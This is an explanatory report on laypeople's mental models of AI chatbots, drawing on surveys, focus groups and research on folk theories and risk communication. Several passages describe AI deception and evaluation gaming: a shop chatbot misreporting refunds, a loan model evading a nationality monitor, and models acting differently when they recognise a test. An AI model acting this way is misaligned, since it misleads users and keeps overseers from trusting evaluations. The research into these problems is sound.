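# How non-experts understand AI chatbots, and what that means for communicating AI safety findings

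## What a mental model is, and what safety reports ask readers to understand

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, put the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion. Very few of them build or study these systems. The companies, government institutes and university groups that do so publish safety findings, some of which sound odd to outsiders, such as that a model deceived someone or that it behaved better when it seemed to recognise a test. Researchers study how non-experts picture a chatbot when they read such a finding, and whether it leaves them with more accurate beliefs or only stronger feelings.

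### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's picture of what a thing is and how it works, which they use to explain and predict what it does. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* (2021) describes mental models as causal beliefs that simplify reality and guide judgement and action even when they are wrong.

A folk theory is an informal explanation of a technology that people share and act on, whether or not it is right. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) says that people pick up folk theories from everyday experience and from one another, while specialists learn theirs from scientific literature and experiments. Educated people can hold folk theories too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) finds informal explanations of language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text,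 and the core of every chatbot) among researchers and policymakers. It counts "just autocomplete" among the folk theories of these models.

Kempton's example was the home thermostat. A thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. While the furnace is on, it runs at a constant rate. Many people treat the thermostat as a valve, like a gas pedal, and expect more heat the further they turn it up. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of this valve theory. This rough estimate rests on 12 people he interviewed, 43 college students in Massachusetts, and a Welsh study of 38 houses in which 62% of residents said a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full.

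The valve theory is wrong, but it works better than the correct theory for one important decision, whether to turn the heat down at night. People who hold it expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, so they have a reason to turn the heat down. Doing so does save energy, because a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who reasoned from the switch theory, insisted that reheating the house would use up whatever they saved. But the valve theory misleads people in other decisions, such as when they turn the dial to the top to warm the house faster. The furnace runs no harder than before, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn the dial back down.

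Thinking of a chatbot as a search engine also works well enough for some questions, such as a famous date, but fails when the chatbot makes up a legal precedent, as happened with the fabricated case citations in the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*. Folk theories are also hard to dislodge. One of Kempton's informants worked out the switch theory during the interview, but seven months later said he had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure beliefs minutes after a correction.

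### How a chatbot is made and used

Developers make a chatbot in three steps, and its use is a fourth:

1. Training on text. Developers run an enormous collection of text through a model, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) until it gives high probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.
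2. Further training on preferred answers and completed tasks. Developers reward answers that human raters like, and solutions that a computer can check, such as working code. This changes the same weights. Lin warns against picturing it as a removable filter over a neutral core.
3. Addition of instructions and tools. A company writes standing instructions for the model and connects it to web search, memory and filters. The result is a deployed system. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a deployed system.
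4. Use. The weights stay fixed while people chat. When a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, the product has stored some text and put it back in front of the model.

During use, the model produces all its text by repeatedly predicting the next word. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In this invented example, the probabilities are 0.80 for "Canberra", 0.15 for "Sydney" and 0.05 for "Melbourne", ignoring thousands of unlikely candidates. The software then chooses one. If it always chooses the most likely, the answer is Canberra every time. If it chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 15 in 100 users will read that the capital is Sydney.

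Developers can make likely words even more likely by setting the temperature, *T*, below 1. The system raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At $T=0.5$, the three probabilities become 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their total, 0.665, gives about 0.962, 0.034 and 0.004. About 3 users in 100 would now see "Sydney". The system adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the step. Unless the product adds a search tool, the system looks nothing up, and it produces wrong answers the same way as right ones. Only 28% of respondents to a 2025 survey chose this description of how AI works, according to Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

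The same step can also produce an action. Suppose a shop uses the model in its customer-service chatbot and connects it to the order records, and a customer asks, "Where is my refund?" Further training and the shop's instructions have made the model likely to continue with a command. The probabilities might be 0.70 for a marker that opens a command, 0.25 for "Your" and 0.05 for everything else. The software picks the marker, the next few predictions spell out a command to check order 4417, and the program around the model runs that command. The result, "not yet issued", is added to the text, and prediction resumes. If the predictions had spelled out a command to pay the refund, and the shop had allowed it, the program would have paid the customer.

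A model in a loop like this can work as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings (the word does not imply feelings). "It only predicts the next word" is true of each step, but it is a poor guide to what the whole system can do. Lin cites a system that connected a language model to public databases to answer genomics questions. It scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

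### Three ways to explain one answer

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes "Your refund is on its way" even though the text it was given says "not yet issued". In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to illustrate three ways of explaining and predicting such behaviour, which he called stances.

Someone taking the physical stance reasons from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. For the refund answer, they would have to follow electrical signals through the chips of a data centre. This would work in principle, but Dennett thought it "a pointless and herculean labor" even for the chess computer. People fall back on the physical stance when something breaks, as when a chatbot writes nothing because the server has lost power.

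Someone who takes the design stance asks what the makers built the system to do and assumes that it works. Raters preferred reassuring replies during training, and the shop instructed the chatbot to keep customers calm, so a reassuring sentence was likely.

Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with information and goals. On this view, the chatbot "knows" that the refund has not gone out and "wants" the customer to stop asking. This explanation can predict different behavior from the design explanation. If the customer adds that she can see the refund status on her own screen, an agent trying to end the complaint would change its story, while a system with only a habit of reassurance would repeat the same cheerful sentence.

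Dennett presented the intentional stance as a practical choice. One can predict a machine's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, without claiming that it really has them. He called such predictions precarious because they fail wherever the system is less rational than the observer assumes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that when a chatbot's behaviour invites talk of intentions, this is not evidence that the model has them. Lin is stricter and would reserve words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles.

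Readers can't tell from a sentence like "the model tried to avoid shutdown" alone which sense the writer meant. Popular versions of the stances can make the senses even harder to tell apart. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned the stances into three short videos, and the intentional one presented the language model as a companion. Treating a system as a companion goes well beyond what Dennett's stance requires, since he took it toward a chess program.

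### Agency and experience

People judge the ability to plan partly separately from the ability to feel. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports on 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, an adult man, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. Each survey covered a single question, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain. The ratings of 18 mental capacities fell into two groups, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, joy and seven others. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People rated God, for example, high in agency and low in experience.

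Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. However, the experience factor accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and agency for a further 8%, so a single scale from "no mind" to "full mind" would capture most of what people reported. The respondents were also volunteers on a website, and the study is far older than today's chatbots. Still, it shows that people can judge agency and experience separately, and safety reports depend on readers doing so. For example, a finding that a model planned several steps toward a goal is evidence about its agency, but not evidence that it felt anything.

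### Deception, evaluation awareness and evaluation gaming

Deception, in the behavioural sense, is output that systematically produces false beliefs in others and serves some outcome, regardless of what the system may feel. A shop's chatbot deceives if it regularly tells customers that refunds are on their way when none have been issued, and complaints fall as a result. If it occasionally names Sydney as Australia's capital, that is just an error. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a similar definition, based on the effect on the receiver rather than on intentions.

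This definition is broad. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind illustrate its range with a scale borrowed from animal research. A stick insect's body fools predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems that try to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To tell the dog's case from the poker player's, they would change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes too.

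Their loan example shows how hard the line is to draw in practice. Researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, using data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether this was planned concealment or a reflex, but guessed it was a reflex because the training task was so narrow. Readers could not tell which it was from a headline saying that an AI deceived its overseers.

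Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, shown in its words or behaviour, that it is probably being tested. For example, a model might write "this looks like a test scenario" before answering. Developers can count such remarks, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that their absence is not evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test.

Evaluation gaming is behaviour that makes a test result misleading about how a model acts in ordinary use. For example, a model might refuse to falsify records in a test but falsify them for a real customer. A test can also overstate the danger. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

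A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour to influence the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one group that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Readers who are told that "the model knew it was a test" therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the result was misleading.

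### When is a reader better informed?

Calibrated understanding means holding each belief as strongly as the evidence supports, which includes being able to tell well-supported reports from weak ones. It involves several beliefs, and a person can be right about some and wrong about others.

| Belief about | Question | For the shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How does it produce an answer? | It predicts text, some of which the software runs as commands |
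| Ability | What can it do? | It can check the order records |
| Reliability | How often does it get this right? | One conversation cannot settle it |
| Agency | Does it pursue an outcome over several steps? | Change what the customer can see, and watch |
| Experience | Does it feel anything? | The refund answer has no bearing on this |
| Danger | What harm could it do, and how likely is that? | Mostly delayed refunds; more if it can move money |

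Learning how chatbots work can leave someone with a less accurate idea of what they can do. For example, a person who correctly learns that chatbots predict words may wrongly conclude that chatbots can't do anything important.

Worry is easier to shift than any of this, and shifting it can look like teaching. In an invented example, strong evidence supports one report and weak evidence supports another, so a well-informed reader would give the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. A reader who cannot tell them apart gives both 0.5 and is off by 0.3 each time. An alarming message that moves both beliefs to 0.7 leaves the reader off by 0.1 on the strong report and 0.5 on the weak one, so the average error is still 0.3. A soothing message that moves both to 0.3 leaves the same average error. Only a message that raises the first belief and lowers the second, say to 0.7 and 0.3, reduces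 the average error to 0.1.

However, a reader's average error can fall without the reader learning which report to believe. If the reader had started by dismissing both reports, at 0.1 each, a general alarm that moved both to 0.5 would cut the average error from 0.4 to 0.3. So a study has to test people on strong and weak claims together. A British study of chatbots and politics, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), did something close to this. It counted a gain in knowledge as more belief in true information and less belief in misinformation, so a general rise in credulity or doubt would not count as learning.

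### The mental-models method of risk communication

Researchers who study older hazards have a procedure for writing messages of this sort. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) start from the norm that a message should cover what people need to know and do not already know. They found that communicators break this norm remarkably often. Communicators ask technical experts what the public ought to hear, have other experts approve the draft, and blame the audience when it misses the point.

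*The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* (LePrevost, Blanchard and Cope, 2011) lists five steps in the method. Researchers first map what experts know about the hazard, then interview members of the audience. Next, they use a questionnaire to learn how common each belief from the interviews is. Finally, they draft a message and test it.

The interviews are meant to uncover beliefs that experts would not have thought to ask about. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. Homeowners assumed that it contaminated a house permanently, like a toxic waste site, when the problem is easily fixed. A leaflet that gave only the size of the risk would not have corrected that belief. Sometimes it is the experts who lack information. In Kenya, food-safety experts had not realised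 that consumers avoided disinfected poultry because they feared the disinfectant.

The questionnaire keeps communicators from correcting mistakes their audience does not make. Some farmworkers in earlier interviews thought pesticides could not pass through skin. LePrevost and colleagues then gave a 19-item questionnaire to 43 people who teach farmworkers about pesticides, and their concern about pesticides entering the body through the skin averaged 5.4 on a six-point scale. A lesson on skin absorption would have told most of these teachers what they already knew, though the sample was small and came from one state.

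For the final test, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend asking readers from the target audience to think aloud as they read the draft. In a report on AI safety, "deceived", "knew" and "tried" are the obvious words to listen for.

The first step is harder for chatbots than it was for radon. Experts can map how training works, what the tools do and where a product stores its memory, but they still disagree about whether a given model conceals something by plan or by reflex, as the loan example shows. A message that omits this disagreement would leave readers more certain than the experts are.

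## The 2025 Searchlight survey: how people think a chatbot produces its answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank in Washington, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. Respondents had to pick one of four answers:

- 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% said that it guesses what words should come next, based on patterns it learned.
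- 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said that a person in the background writes each answer.

These figures come from the blog of Punya Mishra, an education researcher, who used the full dataset Searchlight released to work out how much people understood. Searchlight's own analysis dealt mostly with attitudes to AI. Mishra counts only the next-word answer as correct. The pollsters weighted the sample to match the adult population and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points.

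Most respondents (86%) knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text. Fewer knew how it learns to write. 39% chose the most accurate option, that it "read huge amounts of text", while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older respondents leaned towards programmers' rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to say that it read text.

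In the survey, 51% of respondents chose the right meaning of "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Mishra concludes that half the public does not know that chatbots make things up. That seems too strong, because the wrong options suggest that the question tested knowledge of jargon. Someone who has never seen the word used this way may still know that chatbots invent things.

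### Regular users did no better

Among regular users, 27% chose next-word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same shares as among everyone else. Users did slightly worse than non-users on hallucination, 49% against 52%.

Neither gap is large enough to be good evidence of a difference. About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes. If those are the regular users, their margin of error is about $3.2/\sqrt{0.3} \approx 5.8$ points, so they could be a little better or worse informed than the rest. Even at the top of that range, only a third of them would have chosen next-word prediction.

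This is less surprising than it sounds, because a reply looks much the same whichever of the four processes produced it. Frequent users did better on the question about how models learn, but chatting may not have taught them that either, because younger people and graduates also did better on it, and younger people use chatbots more. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of those under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

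In the same survey, 49% of adults said they use a chatbot, and 24% use one every day. Pew's figure for August 2024 was 33%, but that was the share who had *ever* used a chatbot. More people can say yes to that than to whether they use one now, so the real growth is probably larger. Among users, 83% were at least somewhat confident in their ability to use chatbots. They may well be right, since they can get a recipe from ChatGPT without knowing how it works. But 42% of users also ask for medical advice, where it matters more whether they can guess when an answer is likely to be wrong.

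Non-users might know as much about hallucination as users do because some people presumably avoid chatbots knowing that they make things up. In Pew's survey, 45% of non-users gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and another 30% gave it as a minor reason.

### Problems with the question

The four shares add up to 100%, so Searchlight's respondents had to choose an answer and could not say "not sure". When Pew offered that option on questions about AI, 19% were unsure how AI would affect them personally, and 10% did not know whether they ever read AI summaries in search results.

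How much could guessing distort the results? Suppose that people with no idea spread themselves evenly over the four answers. Only 6% chose the person in the background, so at most 24% of the sample can have been guessing in this way. In that extreme case guesses supply 6 points of every answer. Of the remaining 76%, 39 points went to the database and 22 to next-word prediction, or 51% and 29% of the people who weren't guessing. The database still leads. The 6% who chose a hidden writer, on the other hand, could vanish entirely. That share is barely larger than the 5% who said that chatbots mainly play video games. (Real guessers need not spread evenly. Someone with no idea may well go for "database" because it sounds like something a computer would have.)

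A bigger problem is that many chatbots now do look things up. In Pew's survey, 86% of chatbot users said they use them to search for information, and 60% of all adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. The two products are not clearly separate. Ipsos (2026) asked 264 people who had used Google's Gemini in the past week how they had reached it. Of these, 47% said they had seen a summary above ordinary Google results, and only 39% said they had typed a question into a chat on Gemini's site or app. Someone thinking of this kind of product has a decent reason to tick "looking up".

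They would still be wrong about "the exact answer", since the model writes its own reply from the pages the search finds and may misreport them. But the search makes a large difference to how much people should trust the reply. Lin cites a test of factual questions on which GPT-4's accuracy rose by between 32.6% and 49.0% when it was given search results. The survey question did not say whether the chatbot could search.

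### Lin's four distinctions

The answer that Mishra marks as correct also has a problem. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, lists "just autocomplete" first among six misconceptions about language models. The other five are that models produce the average of the internet, that they just memorise their training data, that they remember either everything or nothing about a user, that safety training is a removable filter, and that models either think like humans or understand nothing.

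Lin's view is compatible with the survey. He agrees that a language model predicts the next piece of text. For him, the misconception is to treat this as a complete account of the system and so draw a false conclusion, such as that it cannot do anything difficult. The survey does not show whether respondents who ticked "guessing what words should come next" would draw that conclusion.

To find where each misconception goes wrong, Lin uses four distinctions:

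1. **Training and the deployed system.** Developers train a model to predict text, but people use a product that adds instructions, tools and filters.
2. **The distribution and the sample.** For any prompt the model has a whole range of possible continuations, each with a probability. A user sees one of them.
3. **Three kinds of memory.** Some information is in the model's weights, as a lossy compression of the training text. Some is in the current conversation, including any pages the product has fetched. The rest is in stores outside the model, such as customer records, and reaches the model only when the product copies it into the conversation.
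4. **Competence and agency.** Doing a task well is one thing, and having aims of one's own is another.

The database answer confuses different kinds of memory. When a shop's chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it relies on its weights, which contain no entry to look up. When it reports the status of order 4417, a program has looked it up in a database. Models can also reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, which looks like retrieval, but Lin says that most of their output recombines patterns from many sources.

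The script answer leaves out the probability distribution. A script gives the same reply to the same question every time, but a chatbot that samples from its probabilities may tell one customer "Canberra" and another "Sydney". The script answer is still partly right, because the deployed system can contain text and rules that people wrote. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In DeepSeek's own app, filters interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which is close to following a script. But training also put refusals into the model's weights, so outside groups that wanted it to discuss these subjects had to retrain it or edit the weights. The modified models reasoned roughly as well as the original.

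Respondents who picture a person writing each answer confuse training with use. People write example answers for the model to learn from, and others rate its attempts, but nobody types the reply to a customer. Mishra counts it as wrong to say that chatbots learn from answers people typed in, as 23% did. "Incomplete" would be fairer, since developers do train models on written questions and answers after the main training on text.

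The next-word answer correctly describes each step, but "guessing" suggests less accurate results than the process can produce. Lin mentions PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads whole scientific papers. Its language model works by predicting text, yet its answers to a set of research questions reached 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week per set of questions.

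None of the survey's four options concerns agency, so the results don't show how many people think a chatbot pursues goals. Few people seem to have that idea readily in mind. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that people think of, 29% named chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction, while fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. Knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word is also not enough to tell whether it has agency, though some people argue that a word predictor cannot deceive.

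Lin's paper is an essay with no data of its own, so it can't show how common each misconception is or whether teaching people the four distinctions would improve their judgement. Lin also assumes that today's models lack unified beliefs and intentions, which some researchers would dispute. The distinctions about training, sampling and memory don't depend on that assumption, and they are the most useful for interpreting the survey's answers.

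### What people say when they can explain themselves

A multiple-choice question shows which of the pollster's explanations people prefer, but researchers have to let people talk to learn how they explain chatbots themselves. Li, Kim and Lou (2026) did this with focus groups of laypeople in *Into the black box*. Participants' folk theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, which is roughly what Searchlight asked about, but also what chatbots are like and what to expect of them. Participants built these theories partly by puzzling out terms such as "machine learning", and partly from their own experience with chatbots and comparisons with familiar objects, and the theories then shaped how they used chatbots. So two people who both choose "database" may have different reasons for that answer and may go on to use chatbots differently.

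Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people in the United States who had used chatbots before. Following the researchers' prompts, each participant tried to book a New York hotel twice, once using Gemini with Google Hotels and once using ChatGPT with the travel site Expedia. After each attempt, they drew a diagram of where they thought their information had gone, explaining it aloud as they drew.

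All 21 participants drew ChatGPT in much the same way, passing the request to Expedia and bringing back the result. Wang and colleagues call this the "agent" model, though they mean a go-between, more like a travel agent than a system that pursues its own goals. Only nine people drew Gemini this way. Four saw Gemini as the key player, which handled the booking itself and exchanged data with Google. Another four saw it as a medium through which they dealt with Google, and the last four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing.

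So 12 of the 21 participants changed their picture when they switched products, within a single interview of about an hour. Wang and colleagues suspect that a logo was a large part of the reason. Participants noticed the Expedia icon in ChatGPT and understood from it that another company was involved, but most did not notice the Google Hotels icon in Gemini. Answers to a question about "a chatbot" in general average over differences like this.

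One participant, an IT worker, said his request went "to Google or maybe the database that Google has". In Searchlight's survey, he might have chosen the database answer and got the question wrong. But he was roughly right about his own task, since a list of available hotels has to come from a database.

Participants' worries also differed along with their pictures of the two systems. Twenty of the 21 had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. People with the same picture still differed in how much they trusted the system. Among those who thought Gemini was Google, a 22-year-old student would not give it his payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while a 43-year-old healthcare worker was not very concerned because Google was a company she knew. The simpler picture of ChatGPT was no more accurate, and Wang and colleagues consider all four pictures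 incomplete or wrong.

This study was small, and the software it used is now old. ChatGPT could not complete a booking at the time, and participants who failed to finish one saw a screenshot of a successful Gemini booking. Wang and colleagues also asked where personal data goes, which is a different question from how a chatbot composes a sentence. But the finding that the same person can have different mental models of different products still applies to the Searchlight survey.

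### Where errors come from, and who is to blame

Mishra thinks the database picture leads people to trust chatbots too much, because they assume a chatbot retrieves verified facts. That is a reasonable guess, but he reports no test of it, and one poll suggests the link is weak. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans use AI for research, but only 21% think they can trust its information most or almost all of the time. Even if everyone in that 21% held the database picture, they would make up less than half of the 45% who chose it in Searchlight's survey. This is only a rough check, because the two polls asked different people, seven months apart. Still, many people seem to picture a database without much trusting its contents.

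The pictures may matter more for how people explain a mistake once they find it. None of these studies asked whom people would blame for a wrong answer, so the entries in this table are inferences from the pictures.

| Picture | Where a wrong answer comes from | Who seems to blame | What is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | A false entry, or a search that found the wrong one | Whoever keeps the records | A citation to a court case that never existed |
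| Script | A line that someone wrote carelessly, or wrote to mislead | The company | Different answers to the same question |
| Person in the background | That person's mistake or lie | The writer and their employer | Instant replies to millions of people |
| Next-word prediction | The same step that produces right answers | Unclear: the developer, the business using it, the user, or nobody | Why one product is so much more reliable than another |

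If the table is right, people who picture chatbots differently will draw different conclusions from a report that a shop's chatbot misled customers about refunds. Someone who pictures a script would naturally assume that the shop wrote lies, and someone who pictures a database would assume that a person entered the wrong refund status. Either could be true, but both explanations assume that somebody put the false statement into the system. Both readers could easily miss the possibility that training made reassuring sentences likely and nobody wrote this one. Someone who thinks of word prediction can understand that possibility, but may dismiss the false statement as a bad guess when it is part of a regular pattern that the shop could fix.

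Lin's distinctions are more useful here than any of the four pictures, because they help identify what to check. If the order record was wrong, the shop should correct its data. If the record was right, someone can ask the chatbot the same question a hundred times to see whether the false answer is a rare sample or the usual one. They can then remove the shop's instruction to keep customers calm and ask again. If the false answers stop, the instruction was at least part of the cause, and it would be odd to blame only the company that trained the model.

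Courts and tribunals can assign legal responsibility before any of this is settled. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

Sometimes the cause is how people use the system. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. These doctors scored 82% to 85%, against 75% for doctors with conventional resources. Lin attributes the gain to the new workflow,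 since the model had not changed. A wrong diagnosis in the first trial may have been due as much to how the doctors and the model worked together as to either of them, and none of Searchlight's four answers points to that cause.

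## Tool, helper or mind: what people say a chatbot is

Searchlight's respondents chose from four explanations that the pollsters had written, whereas Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people write their own. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." with the best metaphor for how AI works, and to give a reason. One person compared AI to a very smart calculator with access to the internet. Another called it "a friend you never had, but maybe never wanted".

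Cheng and colleagues recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They lost four months to technical problems, so they have 12 months of answers. They blocked copying and pasting and threw out 276 answers that read too much like ChatGPT's, which left about 11,800 metaphors.

### Twenty metaphors

To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each metaphor into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings got similar numbers. A clustering program found 50 groups, and the team merged these by hand into 20. For example, they put a chef combining ingredients together with "stringing together ideas". About 10% of the metaphors fitted none of the groups. These are some of the 20:

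| Metaphor | Share | Trend | Typical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change | A calculator, an engine, a Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change | An extra brain that helps to solve problems |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell | Google with one answer instead of a list of links |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose | An employee who is useful but makes mistakes |
| Robot | 8% | Rose | A machine from science fiction, such as the Terminator |
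| Computer | 7% | Fell | Software with more power to process data |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose | A professor or a coach |
| Friend | 2% | Rose | A friend who knows almost everything |
| God | 1% | Rose | A being that knows everything |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change | Someone who copies others' work and takes their jobs |

Search engines and libraries (another 5%) together make up only 14% of the answers, although 45% of Searchlight's respondents said that a chatbot looks up its answer in a database. So people may be more likely to accept the database explanation when someone offers it than to think of it themselves. But Cheng and colleagues asked about "AI" rather than chatbots, and Pew found that chatbots are not the first kind of AI that comes to mind for most people.

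The researchers also scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they had a language model estimate how probable it is that "he" or "she" would stand in the place of "AI" in the sentence, and how probable "it" would be. The score is

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

and a metaphor counts as human-like if the score is above zero. Take "AI is a teacher", and suppose that the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.30 and "it" 0.10. The score is then $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, so the metaphor counts as human-like. For "AI is a library", the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.50, which gives about −3.9.

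To score warmth and competence, the team started from 6,180 words that earlier research had linked to high or low levels of each. They measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much closer a metaphor's meaning was to the warm words than to the cold ones, and did the same for competence. Some of the results are odd. "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both scored as warm, while a metaphor about a friend who can't get up and leave scored as cold. Mistakes like these can average out over hundreds of answers, but the score of a single answer is weak evidence about the person who wrote it.

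On average, all 20 groups scored as competent, and all but the thieves scored as warm. Over the 16 months, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These changes are proportional, so a warmth score that starts close to zero can rise by 41% without moving far along the scale. The direction of the changes is more convincing than their size. If nothing had really changed, about one of the 20 metaphors would have shown a statistically significant trend by chance, but at least ten did.

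Different people answered each month, so the results don't show whether individuals changed their minds. Cheng and colleagues also avoid saying what caused the shift. Chatbots and stories about them both spread quickly during these months, and either may have contributed.

### Metaphors and trust

After giving their metaphor, participants answered three questions about how much they trusted AI and five about whether they meant to use it in future. Age, gender, ethnicity, month and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their three scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. So a person's metaphor helps predict their trust in AI, but most of the differences in trust between people have other sources.

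How much people already used AI was the best predictor of both attitudes, followed by warmth and competence. Human-likeness mattered less. The metaphors "brain" and "god" were associated with more trust and "thief" with much less, though only 57 people used the thief metaphor.

Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did but trusted AI less. Non-white participants also gave more human-like metaphors than white participants did, and trusted AI more. Trust seems to depend more on whether a comparison is flattering than on whether it is human. Even warmth was only weakly correlated with human-likeness across individual answers (0.17).

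Cheng and colleagues worry that warm comparisons encourage more trust than chatbots deserve, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". This is sensible advice for a system that only answers questions, but "tool" is a poor description of an agent that works through a task by itself, because a tool does nothing until someone uses it. The survey also can't show that changing the metaphor would change the trust, since people who already trust AI may choose warmer comparisons.

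### How conscious is ChatGPT?

Someone who uses a metaphor such as "friend" for AI may or may not think it feels anything. In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming (*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, 2024) asked 300 American adults directly about ChatGPT's capacity for phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. Participants rated it from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third chose 1. The study counts the other 67%, who chose any higher number, as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT.

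Much of the press coverage dropped the word "possibility". The University of Waterloo's headline was "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes", and Futurism wrote that two-thirds of people "seem to erroneously believe that ChatGPT is conscious". But the average rating was about 26, and the 67% includes people who chose 2 as well as people who chose 100.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans in July and August 2024. This time 43% chose 1, the average was about 22, and the median was 6. The 57% who chose a number above 1 gave ChatGPT about 37 on average. The same figure for 2023 works out at about 38, so nearly all of the fall in the overall average came from more people choosing 1. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed, and don't claim that opinion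 had changed.

A Polish survey, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, used the same scale with 1,736 people, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. So the pattern isn't limited to Americans, though the Polish figure has the same weakness as the American one.

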